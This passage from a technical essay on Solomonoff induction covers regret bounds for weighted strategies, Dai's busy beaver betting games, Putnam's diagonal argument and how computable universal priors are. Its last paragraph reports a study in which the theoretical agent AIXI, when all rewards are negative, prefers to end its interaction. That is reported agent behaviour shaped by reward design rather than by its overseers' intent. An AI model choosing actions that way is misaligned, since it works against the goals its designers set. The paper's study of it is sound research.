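A different reply is that every deterministic method has an enemy of this kind. The construction uses nothing about M except that its calls are fixed in advance by the data. Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *Online Prediction*, presents it as a general impossibility result, in which the adversary makes the learner lose all T rounds while the better of the two constant guesses loses at most T/2. So the guessing game gives no reason to prefer another deterministic method to M. It does refute the claim that M's choices are always about as good as any program's. (If the deterministic method is a program, its enemy is a program too, and M would soon learn to predict that enemy.)

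### Tossing a coin on purpose

A player who makes each prediction by tossing a fair coin expects to break even on any sequence, provided nobody can foresee the tosses. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* traces the need for randomness to a 1965 result by Thomas Cover, which showed that a learner must randomise if it has to compete with at least two rules on data of any kind.

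Pure coin tossing also earns nothing on predictable data. The inductor could instead call 1 with the probability M assigns to it. On the contradicting sequence, it would expect to lose less than seven dollars in total. But on a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, it would be right in only 5/9 of the rounds, while always calling heads would be right in 2/3.

The researcher Paul Christiano suggested a better method, which puts weights on strategies instead of predictions. Each computable strategy gets a starting weight. In every round, the player picks a strategy at random in proportion to the current weights and follows it. The player then multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell}$, where ℓ is the loss the strategy would have incurred and η is a small number called the learning rate. Christiano thought this would keep the player within a constant of the best computable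 strategy, on average over the random picks, in any game where each round's payoff is bounded and depends only on that round's choice.

The method does work, but the gap isn't a constant. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) restates the standard bound. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and T rounds, the expected regret relative to a strategy of weight w is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}.$$

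A small learning rate makes the first term large, because good strategies take a long time to gain weight. A large one makes the second term large, because the player follows recent luck too closely. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln(1/w)/T}$, which gives a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln(1/w)}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and a weight of $2^{-10}$, the best learning rate is about 0.074. Each of the bound's two terms is then about 93, so the bound is about 186. In the guessing game, a win and a loss differ by two dollars, so the bound doubles to $372, which is still far better than falling $10,000 behind. Over a million rounds, the bound before doubling grows from 186 to about 1,860, but the average per round shrinks from 0.019 to 0.002.

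No method can keep the shortfall below a fixed constant as the number of rounds grows. Suppose the bits are 10,000 fair coin tosses. Any method is then right 5,000 times on average. But one bit usually comes up more often than the other, and the constant guess that matches it is right about 5,040 times on average. So for every method, there is some sequence of 10,000 bits on which it makes at least about 40 fewer correct predictions than the better of the two constant guesses. This shortfall also grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

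The scoring game has a constant bound because log loss rewards a compromise. *MetaCURL* (2024) compares the regret of the same weighting method under two kinds of loss. The regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ for losses that are merely convex, but for losses with enough curvature (exp-concave losses) it stays below $\ln(1/w)/\eta$ if all the weights start out equal. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives this second bound for unequal weights, whatever the data. Log loss in natural logarithms is exp-concave with η = 1. The factor $e^{-\ell}$ is then the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome, so the weights change exactly as in Bayes's rule and the bound is M's regret bound. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 can be averaged to 0.5, but there is no such compromise between a strategy that calls 0 and one that calls 1.

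Choosing η well in advance requires knowing the number of rounds and which strategy will turn out best. If the player picks 0.074 with a weight of $2^{-10}$ in mind and the best strategy has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound rises to about 1,024, compared with 589 for the right η. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) gives a method that removes this need. It allows infinitely many strategies with arbitrary weights, including all computable predictors, and changes the learning rate during play. The player adds random noise to each strategy's record, adjusts for the strategy's complexity, and follows whichever strategy comes out best. With arbitrary weights, the regret is at most of the order of $k\sqrt{L}$, where k is the complexity of the best strategy and L is its total loss. A hierarchical version of the method improves this to $\sqrt{kL}$.

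An example shows why the noise matters. Suppose one strategy's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1, … and another's are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A player who always follows the current leader loses a full point in every round after the first, while each strategy loses only about half a point per round on average. This happens because the strategy in the lead is always about to lose a point. An unlucky pattern of losses can cause this without an intelligent adversary.

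The first of two limits on randomising is that it works only if nobody can foresee the random numbers. People who use randomised methods generally take their numbers from a deterministic program designed to avoid patterns that the environment might contain. They use physical noise only against a real adversary, as in cryptography. This point came up in connection with Yudkowsky's blog post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. An adversary powerful enough to work out M's predictions could also run such a program, so the player would need physical noise.

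The second, more serious limit is that the bound assumes a choice affects only the payoff in the same round. Suppose that in round 1 the player picks +1 or −1, the world then picks +1 or −1, and the player receives the product of the two, in dollars, in every round from then on. Whatever probabilities the player used in round 1, the world can make the expected payoff zero or negative forever, while one of the two simplest strategies gains a dollar per round. No weighting of strategies can prevent this, because the first choice can't be undone.

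### Will a 0 ever come again?

In 2008, before the guessing game, Dai tried another way to beat the inductor. The data are BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(2) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(3) 1s, and so on. After each symbol, the predictor gives the probability that another 0 will ever appear. A mathematician who suspects the sequence's source stays confident of another 0, however long the current run of 1s gets. Dai claimed that the inductor's probability approaches zero.

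Within a single run, the claim is right. Let x be the data up to and including the latest 0, and suppose that t ones have followed. Write c for the share of M(x) that belongs to programs which print x and then 1s forever. This share is positive, since such programs exist, and the new 1s never refute them. The programs that will print another 0 have a combined weight of

$$R_t = \sum_{s\ge t} M(x\,1^s\,0),$$

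where $1^s$ stands for s ones in a row. No output can begin with two of these strings, so the sum over all s is at most M(x). A finite sum has a tail that shrinks to zero, so $R_t$ tends to zero. The probability of another 0 is at most $R_t/(R_t + c\,M(x))$, and it therefore tends to zero as well.

M's probability of another 0 falls very slowly during a run of 1s. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies the same question using the probability M assigns to a non-black raven after seeing only black ones. On any computable sequence without a counterexample, this probability tends to zero, but more slowly than any computable function that does so. This is because a short program can specify an enormous number and print the exception only after that many observations. The same holds for a run of 1s after a fixed past, so the runs needed to lower M's probability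 of another 0 substantially are of busy beaver length, as Dai's are.

The more surprising a run's length is, given the earlier ones, the lower the probability gets before the run ends. The lengths in Dai's first version aren't surprising enough. The first n bits of Chaitin's constant Ω are enough to compute BB(n), so a program can guess one new bit for each run by tossing a coin and compute the run lengths from its guesses. The program loses one bit per run, and M's total loss is at most a constant more than the program's. If M's probability of ever seeing another 0 is below 1/1,000 when the 0 arrives, M loses about ten bits or more at once, so in the long run this can happen in at most about a tenth of the runs. Dai's 2009 sequence instead has runs of BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, where each length requires many more new bits than the last.

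A computable predictor can keep the probability that another 0 will eventually appear at exactly 1. As before, it can do this by giving the next symbol a probability of 1/(t + 2) of being 0 after t ones in the current run. The typical wait for a 0 grows with the length of the run. After a million 1s, this predictor gives a probability of about 1/2 that a 0 will appear within the next million symbols.

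Hutter treats this same feature as a defect. A rule that can never assign "1s forever" a high probability can't confirm that all ravens are black, however many black ones are seen. After 1,000 black ravens from a population of a million, it gives the generalisation a probability of about 0.1%, which Rathmanner and Hutter reject as contrary to common sense and scientific practice. Hutter's remedy of giving "1s forever" some probability at the start is sensible for ravens but produces the wrong answer in Dai's game.

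The wrong answer costs almost nothing in log loss. Take the simplest version of the remedy, a mixture that gives a weight of 1/2 to "1s forever" and 1/2 to the waiting-time predictor. Suppose that a million 1s appear, followed by a 0:

| Predictor | Chance of another 0 ever, after a million 1s | Bits lost on the 1s | Bits lost on the 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 39.9 |
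| Mixture | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 39.9 | 40.9 |

The mixture gives a probability near 1 that no 0 will ever appear. When a 0 does appear, the mixture's total log loss is exactly one bit more than the waiting-time predictor's. The gap is this small because the waiting-time predictor had given a million 1s in a row a probability of only about one in a million, so it had already accumulated a large loss during the run. The same reasoning applies to M. Dominance holds for the probability of the whole sequence, so M's total loss exceeds the waiting-time predictor's by at most a constant, even when one gives a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1 that a 0 will eventually appear.

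Yudkowsky replied to Dai that if someone asks the mathematician for the probability of a 0 at each step, the answers come from a computable process and are in the mixture. If the question is about "eventually", the inductor should receive it as a separate input, just as the human does. That suggestion doesn't quite work, because somebody can record a "yes" when the 0 arrives, but nobody can ever record a "no". M would come to predict that any recorded answer is "yes", but it would not assign a higher probability to the current question getting an answer.

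Dai's explanation was that the mathematician doesn't update like a Bayesian. Let H be the hypothesis that the runs have busy beaver lengths. The mathematician estimates the chance of a 0 given H and then sees another 1. A Bayesian with rival hypotheses would shift some belief away from H, but the mathematician keeps H and concludes that the next busy beaver number must be larger than expected.

Suppose the mathematician predicts the wait for the next 0 using any computable probability distribution that makes another 0 certain to come eventually. A program can then work out from the earlier runs the time by which the 0 has a 99% chance of having come. Since the numbers BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), … outgrow anything such a program can compute from the earlier ones, from some point on every run lasts beyond that time. The mathematician knows this in advance, and so gives a 99% probability that the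 0 will come by that time while being able to predict that it will come later. No single consistent probability distribution contains both opinions, and Yudkowsky suspected an inconsistency of this sort. The probabilities that the mathematician states at each step are still consistent with one another, and log loss scores only those probabilities.

### A sure payoff against a bet on the next 0

Dai's 2009 example turns this into a betting game, intended as the natural case Yudkowsky had asked for. The stream again consists of runs of 1s of length BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), and so on, with a 0 after each run. In every round the player either takes a sure payoff of $2^{-100}$ dollars or bets on 0, which pays one dollar if the next symbol is a 0 and nothing otherwise. A human who understands the sequence takes the sure payoff every time, except perhaps in the first few runs. Betting on 0 until one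 appears would mean giving up $2^{-100}$ dollars in every round of a run, and the later runs are so long that these payments add up to far more than a dollar.

An inductor that maximises its expected payoff in each round bets on 0 whenever M's probability for a 0 is above $2^{-100}$. Hutter shows that after n ones from the start, this probability is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor, so it jumps when n has a short description, such as $2^{20}$. After earlier runs, the probability depends roughly on how many bits it takes to describe the current run's length given the past. For example, Dai says the inductor would bet on 0 when the current run is twice as long as the previous one. The actual run lengths soon take more than 100 additional bits to describe, so the inductor takes the sure payoff in exactly the rounds where the 0 appears.

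The inductor wastes many bets, but each costs only $2^{-100}$ dollars. Fewer than $2^{100}$ run lengths have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so by this count the inductor loses less than a dollar in a run. A firmer argument doesn't rely on complexity. M's probabilities for a 0 in the successive rounds of one run are $M(x1^t0)/M(x1^t)$. The numerators add up to at most M(x), and each denominator is at least c M(x), so the probabilities add up to at most 1/c. At most $2^{100}/c$ of them can exceed $2^{-100}$, so the total waste in the run is at most 1/c dollars. If c were 10%, meaning that M gave the 1s a 10% chance of going on forever after the last 0, this bound would be ten dollars. The sure payoffs in a run of length BB($2^n$) come to BB($2^n$)/$2^{100}$ dollars, so as n grows, the waste soon becomes negligible by comparison.

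Dai assumed that the mistakes go on forever, but this isn't obvious. A computable rule can predict a 1 whenever the current run is exactly twice as long as the one before, and after the first few runs this rule is always right. By the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues on selected bits, M's probability for a 0 at those places tends to zero, so the inductor bets there only finitely often. The same is true for any length that a fixed program computes from the earlier runs. Learning not to bet is harder at lengths such as BB($2^n + 10$). No program can compute these from the earlier runs alone, but about ten more bits of Ω are enough to compute them from BB($2^n$). So Dai may well be right, though whether M's probability for a 0 stays above $2^{-100}$ at such places depends on constants that nobody has worked out.

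Even then, the mistakes would be extremely rare. The run of length BB(1,024) is only the eleventh. The inductor's shortfall can eventually exceed any fixed amount, but its average per round goes to zero.

Dai foresaw this objection and offered a slower sequence, in which each run's length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given all the earlier runs. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so every run is shorter than $2^{101}$ and always ends in a 0. But every length below the actual one has a description of at most 100 bits, while the actual one doesn't. If M's probabilities follow these complexities closely, the inductor bets on 0 in nearly every round of the run and stops just when the 0 arrives. The mistakes are now frequent only because the sequence is defined around the threshold at which M bets, which makes it a version of the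 contradicting sequence and no longer the natural case that Yudkowsky wanted.

### Choosing between options whose value nobody can compute

Dai concluded that the human who takes the sure payoff in these games is reasoning with an uncomputable distribution, in which every symbol of the busy beaver sequence is certain. The human can't calculate those symbols, but can prove that always taking the sure payoff earns more than always betting on 0. More generally, Dai argued, an agent may be able to prove that option A has a higher expected value than option B without being able to compute either value. It would then act on probabilities that no program in M's mixture outputs.

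In his shortest example, an agent believes the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100) and would win a prize of BB(101) for guessing a 0 correctly. The expected prize is BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than 1 because busy beaver numbers increase, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff prefers the bet to a sure payoff of 1.

BB(100) is a particular integer, so a program with the necessary information built in can print it, and M's mixture includes a predictor that gives 0 a probability of 1/BB(100). When someone raised this in a later discussion, Dai changed the example to BB($2^{100}$). A person can write that number in a few symbols, but a program that prints it needs about $2^{100}$ bits, so the program's weight in M is extremely small. Such notation gives the person an advantage, but only in comparisons that the person can prove.

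In reply, Yudkowsky asked for the decision problem. Since the regret bound rules out a lasting advantage in prediction, he asked how an agent could have a lasting advantage in its choices unless an adversary was arranging the outcomes. He also thought beliefs were simpler than decisions, and said he would trust a proof more if it started from correct beliefs and worked towards correct choices.

Demski found it interesting that the agent in Dai's bet can't compute the prize but knows how the prize compares with the probability. He found it hard to see how an agent could act on this without a specific value for the bet. Dai replied that a proof of the comparison is enough, but conceded that often there will be no proof either way. Choosing in those cases requires a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai didn't have. He later noticed that a similar idea was already in Jürgen Schmidhuber's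 Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai would have let such a machine look for likely improvements as well as provable ones, since humans can act on both.

In Dai's busy beaver game, the proof leads the human to take the sure payoff every time, a strategy that any program can follow. A weighted mixture of strategies includes it, however the human arrived at it. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current round, so the square-root bound applies to both this game and the slower version. With payoffs this small, the bound takes a long time to become useful. If the strategy has a weight of $2^{-10}$, then until about round $2^{202}$ the bound permits more regret than the total the human could have earned.

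## Checking whether any predictor can cover every hypothesis

The regret bound guarantees M's performance only relative to the predictors in its mixture. If a single predictor covered every hypothesis anyone could propose, we would not need to worry about what the mixture leaves out. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no usable predictor can cover every hypothesis.

### A computable sequence for every computable predictor

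Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, whose *On Inductive Logic* treats probability as a logical relation between two sentences, the degree to which some evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam saw such a logic as the design for a learning machine. If there were one correct degree of confirmation, a computer that used it to predict would be the best possible learner.

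To cover every computable hypothesis, a predictor must eventually give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, and keep doing so, whenever the data follow a computable pattern. The predictor must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could build it. Putnam proved that no predictor meets both conditions.

The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence against it. Compute the predictor's probability that the first bit is 1. If it is above 1/2, write down a 0, and otherwise write down a 1. Show the predictor this bit, compute its next probability, and continue in the same way. These instructions are a program, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit in every round, while a program that prints the sequence loses nothing. (If the predictor's probabilities are only available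 to a requested precision, checking whether one exceeds 1/2 might never finish. It is enough to compute both probabilities to within 0.01 and write the bit with the lower result, whose true probability is then at most 0.51.)

Here is the construction at work on Laplace's rule of succession:

| Round | 1s so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
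| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

Laplace's rule loses 7.1 bits over the first six rounds of the simple sequence 101010…, compared with 6 bits for a fair coin.

Adding the missing pattern to a predictor doesn't solve the problem, however many times this is done, because the result is still a program and the construction works on every program. Suppose a new predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to "101010… forever". Its probability that the first bit is 1 is 3/4, so the construction makes that bit 0. This rules out the added pattern, leaving only Laplace's rule, and the construction goes on to produce 01101010…. Adding this sequence to the mixture leads to another missing sequence.

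Putnam's example of a pattern was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and proposed considering only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. A computable predictor can learn every deterministic law of this kind, so the restriction avoids the contradiction. Laplace's rule still fails, because it can't learn alternation, which is a law of this kind. But people can notice that the red positions are the primes, and Putnam thought any adequate account of their reasoning had to allow for this.

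Putnam also thought scientists escape the problem because they propose theories. If they always predict with the earliest proposed theory that fits the data so far, they will eventually settle on the true theory, provided someone proposes it. Putnam objected that on Carnap's view "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

Sterkenburg finds no real difference between the two approaches here. Success in both depends on who supplies the theories. If a program generates them, then the scientists' whole method is a program and the construction defeats it. If they come from outside, a Bayesian can add them to a mixture as they arrive.

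### An escape that fails for predictions

A mixture of all computable measures learns every computable pattern, but no program can compute it. Semimeasures seem to allow weaker forms of both of Putnam's conditions to hold. The method is easier to see with functions on whole numbers.

Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that give an output for every input, as $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ Then the function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable and would always give an output. But it would differ from each $f_n$ at input $n$, so it couldn't be on the list. Therefore no program can produce such a list.

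If we also allow functions that run forever on some inputs, a program can list them all, because it only has to list the texts of programs. This time g is on the list, perhaps as number 57. Then g(57) is defined as g(57) + 1, which would be a contradiction if g(57) had a value, but the computation of g(57) never finishes.

A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures because their probabilities are allowed to add up to less than 1. Their mixture, M, is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it dominates. A program can't carry out Putnam's construction against M, because approximations from below may never show that a probability is at most 1/2.

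However, a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and approximating the top and bottom from below doesn't approximate the ratio from below. Suppose a search has so far found programs that print x with a total weight of 4/16, and those that go on to print a 1 have a total weight of 3/16. The estimated probability of a 1 is 3/4. If the search then finds a program with weight 2/16 that prints x followed by a 0, the estimate drops to 3/6. If it next finds another program with weight 2/16 that prints x followed by a 1, the estimate rises to 5/8.

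Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no procedure can approximate M's predictions from below. Their proof uses the sequence of matching pairs on which M, without rescaling, never becomes sure of the second bits. The hybrid described earlier uses M's probabilities for the first bit of each pair and copies that bit to predict the second. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, a program could also approximate the hybrid's, so the hybrid would be in the mixture. The regret bound would then limit M's total loss on the second bits, but on this sequence that loss grows without limit.

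Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that is closer to Putnam's. Suppose again that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We run the approximations for the data 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until one of them shows that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This search must succeed because "1s forever" is computable, so M's probability for another 1 eventually rises above 1/2. We write down that many 1s, followed by a 0. We then search for a further run of 1s after which M again gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, append that run and another 0, and repeat.

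A program could carry out all of this, so M would have to learn the resulting sequence. But M loses more than one bit at each of the sequence's infinitely many 0s, which contradicts the regret bound. The search works only because the estimates never fall; otherwise it might stop at an estimate of 0.6 that later dropped to 0.4.

M's predictions are limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right value. Leike and Hutter worked out how computable several versions of M are:

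| Version | Probability of a whole sequence | Probability of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | A program's estimates rise towards it (lower semicomputable) | A program's guesses settle in the end, after going up and down (limit-computable) |
| M, rescaled at each step | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable, but a program with a halting oracle can approach it from above | Even with a halting oracle, a program can only make guesses that settle in the end |
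| The same, rescaled to a total of 1 | As for its next-bit probabilities | Even with a halting oracle, a program can only make guesses that settle in the end |

Each entry in the first two rows is the best possible. For the last two rows, Leike and Hutter proved this only for particular choices of universal machine.

Removing the programs that stop printing makes M less computable because deciding which ones to remove is harder than the halting problem. For example, a program that prints a bit each time it finds a new pair of primes that differ by 2 should stay only if there are infinitely many such pairs. A halting oracle can determine whether there is another pair beyond a given point, but whether the program should stay depends on there being another pair beyond every point.

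Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of learning should at least be limit-computable, because ordinary machines can't approach anything beyond that. One can stop a program for a limit-computable quantity at any time and take its current answer. The answer is close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but in general nobody can tell whether it has.

### The argument returns with every oracle

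Sterkenburg shows that there is still no best predictor if we define the possible methods as all limit-computable predictors. A quantity is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it, so such a program can carry out Putnam's construction against any limit-computable predictor. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, but the predictor never learns it.

Rescaled M is one of these predictors, and the sequence the construction builds against it is the one that always contradicts the inductor in Dai's guessing game. A stronger predictor could learn that sequence. Let $M_1$ be the mixture of all semimeasures that programs with a halting oracle can approximate from below. It covers every sequence that a program with a halting oracle can print, so its total loss on the contradicting sequence is finite. But computing the predictions of $M_1$ takes a stronger oracle,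 one for the halting problem of machines that already have a halting oracle. A program with that stronger oracle can build a sequence that $M_1$ never learns.

Sterkenburg's two proofs carry over to every level of this hierarchy. At each level, the class of semimeasures contains a universal member, but that member's predictions are harder to compute than the semimeasures in the class.

The stronger predictors are still consistent. Ord and Kieu (2003), in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, point out that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. One type can compute the diagonal function of a weaker type without contradiction. So $M_1$ and the mixtures above it are well defined, though the hierarchy has no top.

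### Would a richer language do better?

One could replace programs with mathematical definitions instead of adding oracles one at a time, and give each object a prior weight based on the length of its shortest definition. A language for arithmetic can define the answers of a halting oracle, although no program can compute them. Dai looked for a truly universal prior of this kind and found two arguments that none exists.

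One of them uses a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. Every sentence of arithmetic can be given a code number, so formulas of arithmetic can refer to sentences of arithmetic. Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If one were, arithmetic would contain a sentence equivalent to "the sentence with code number k is not true", where k is its own code number. That sentence would be true if and only if it was false. The same goes for any richer language that includes arithmetic.

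Suppose a prior covers everything definable in some language L, and aliens offer a device that they say correctly determines whether any given sentence of L is true. If the claim is true, the device's answers can't be defined in L, because truth for L can't be defined in L. The prior therefore gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, while a person would give it a small positive probability.

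This is the halting-oracle box problem again, in a stronger language. As before, only the infinite record of answers gets probability zero, and a predictor using the prior can still learn to rely on the device.

Dai wanted either a method that gives such devices a positive probability for every formal language, or a principled reason why their probability should be zero. Yudkowsky replied that, for any collection of languages, no language in the collection can define the truth predicate for the whole collection. So none of them can express Dai's demand in full. This limit on languages holds for any prior, and Dai agreed that Tarski's theorem causes problems beyond attempts to generalise Solomonoff induction.

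Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, make the difficulty precise for priors over sentences. They start from Putnam's demand that an inductive logic have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people can access. A natural set of rules gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. It also includes a limit rule, which says that the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Under these rules, the sentences of pure arithmetic with probability 1 are exactly the true ones. If arithmetic could define these probabilities, it could define its own truth, which is impossible. It therefore can't define them, and no program with any of the oracles above can compute them.

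If we keep the limit rule, it doesn't help to require probability 1 only for what the standard axioms of arithmetic prove. Take Goldbach's conjecture. If it is true, a finite calculation proves it for each even number, so for every n, the claim that it holds for the first n cases has probability 1. By the limit rule, the whole conjecture has probability 1, even if no one can prove it. If it is false, a calculation proves that some even number is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. A reasoner who obeys the limit rule must therefore know from the start whether the conjecture is true. The same reasoning extends step by step to every sentence of arithmetic.

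Mercier and colleagues then drop the limit rule and require only that provable sentences get probability 1 and that, for two provably incompatible sentences, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Some limit-computable priors meet these conditions. An algorithm can build one by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. It uses a halting oracle to check whether a refutation exists. The resulting prior gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, so it can't learn, but a weighted average of several such priors, each built starting from different observations, does respond to evidence.

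No prior of this kind is computable. If one were, a program could go through the sentences, choosing each sentence or its negation so that everything chosen so far had positive joint probability. The choices would form a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, which no program can produce, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Such a prior can't be approximated from below either. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a program could use rising estimates of both to compute each one to any precision.

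So the richer language leads back to limit-computable probabilities, the same level as M's predictions. Mercier and colleagues consider this level useless for finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". Leike and Hutter agree with them on the mathematics but judge it much less harshly. Statisticians also rely on methods that are only guaranteed to work in the long run, but they usually know how fast those methods converge. Nobody has a guaranteed rate of convergence for a limit-computable prior.

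### The first object with an absurdly low probability

Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest integer not definable in under twenty words". That phrase has fewer than twenty words and seems to define the integer. Dai takes any probability distribution P over a list of objects and considers the first object x with a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents of that many 3s.

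Such an x exists if the list is infinite, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. The description of x in the last paragraph takes only a few words, plus whatever it takes to define P. A universal prior that favours short descriptions should give x a reasonable probability, but P gives it almost none, so P isn't universal, whatever P is.

Even if the definition of P were long, say a million bits, x would still deserve a probability of very roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which is enormous compared with 1/3↑↑↑3.

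A better objection is that the description doesn't compute anything. If P is computable, a program can go through the list and find x, and M gives x far more probability than P does, so Dai's argument is correct and computable priors aren't universal. But suppose P gives each finite string the probability that a universal machine with random input prints it and stops. Finding x then requires knowing that a probability is below some threshold, and approximations from below never establish that. Solomonoff induction doesn't count the phrase as a description of x, because no program can use it to produce x.

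Dai answered that nobody can be sure that physics rules out a device that finds x and shows it to us. With a less extreme threshold of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, x would be a string of about a million bits, which a device could print. Someone who weighted objects by their definitions might give this string a probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$, so M would seem to be 990,000 bits worse. But a computable reasoner who believed the device's description could give a high probability to "the string that fits this description" and still have no general way to work out its bits, so they would lose about as much as M when predicting them.

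Demski suggested that a prior might depend on more than description length, and asked whether the paradox could be stated without assuming otherwise. Dai responded with a version based on dominance. For each positive integer n, let $x_n$ be the first object to which P assigns a probability below 1/3↑↑↑n. A new distribution P′ assigns $x_n$ a probability of $1/3^n$ and distributes the remaining probability in proportion to P.

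For example, let P give the number k a probability of $2^{-k}$. Since 3↑↑↑1 is 3, $x_1$ is the first number with a probability below 1/3, which is 2, and P′ gives it a probability of 1/3. Since 3↑↑↑2 is about 7.6 trillion, $x_2$ is 43. P gives 43 a probability of about one in 8.8 trillion, while P′ gives it 1/9, nearly a trillion times as much. For $x_3$ the ratio is at least 3↑↑↑3 divided by 27. The ratios grow without limit, so no fixed fraction of P′ stays below P everywhere, which means P doesn't dominate P′.

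This is another diagonal construction. Putnam writes down whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, and Dai gives more probability to the objects that P considers least likely. If P is computable, so is P′, as in Putnam's proof. If P is the halting version of M described above, finding the least likely objects requires a halting oracle, so P′ falls outside the class that P dominates.

Defining P′ requires a language at most one level above P's in the Tarski hierarchy, a series of languages in which each can define truth for the ones below it. Demski first thought that Dai's object had no place in this hierarchy because it referred to every level. Dai replied that for any particular P it needs only one more level, and that the problem arises when someone talks about all well-defined distributions at once. Even if that general claim has no proper meaning, it is easy to defeat any particular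 candidate for a universal prior.

### What a computable reasoner would gain

Demski thought that a good theory might still be subject to this paradox but convincingly explain why that is acceptable. Yudkowsky's defence of Solomonoff induction is the best candidate for such an explanation. A computable agent could only follow a program that approximates a richer prior such as $M_1$, and the regret bound covers every program. The richer prior itself would do better on some sequences, but only if someone could use it.

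This defence doesn't single out M. Demski pointed out that other uncomputable distributions dominate it, including one by Jürgen Schmidhuber that isn't limit-computable. Programs can approximate M in the limit, which might be a reason to stop at M. But one could also partly approximate Schmidhuber's distribution by using a theorem prover to show that particular descriptions converge, and Demski wondered whether this would differ significantly from approximating M. In terms of the regret bound, the difference would be at most a constant, because a theorem prover is also a program.

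Dai looked for a counterpart in logic and suggested a language containing all the truths that computable minds can prove. No computable mind could prove a truth outside it, so there would be no point in extending it. Demski replied that such a language would contain every truth that has a finite statement, because for each one there is a computable logic that has it as an axiom. The difficulty is knowing which axioms are true. M is in a similar position, since for every finite sequence there is a program that prints it. M avoids triviality by weighting the programs, and the data show which ones to trust.

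The defence does not address Dai's observation that people can always consider a device one level beyond any given language. But adding a truth predicate to a language is a mechanical step. A program that writes descriptions of languages can take this step as easily as a person can, and neither ever reaches a language that needs no further extension.

### What the missing probability might mean

M escapes Putnam's construction only because some of its probability goes missing, so it matters whether the missing part has a sensible meaning. After a first 1, the toy machine with four programs gives 17/22 to another 1 and 1/22 to a 0, and 4/22 is missing. There are at least three ways to read this:

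| Reading | Probability that the next bit is 1 | The missing 4/22 |
|---|---|---|
| The output may end | 17/22, or 0.77 | The probability that no more bits come |
| Ignorance | Anywhere from 17/22 to 21/22, or 0.77 to 0.95 | Could belong to either bit |
| Rescaling | 17/18, or 0.94 | Shared between the bits in proportion |

The toy machine fits the first reading well, because one of its programs prints a single 1 and then nothing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* interprets a semimeasure this way, as the probability that a possibly finite string begins with x. It also describes how to restore ordinary probabilities by assigning the missing probability to an extra symbol outside the alphabet.

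*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the end of all observations as an agent's death. It studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that uses a version of M to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. The paper interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. It also proves that, for agents that maximise reward, this is equivalent to adding a death state in which every reward is zero. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the sign of the rewards. If every reward is negative, the agent prefers to end the interaction, because zero is higher.

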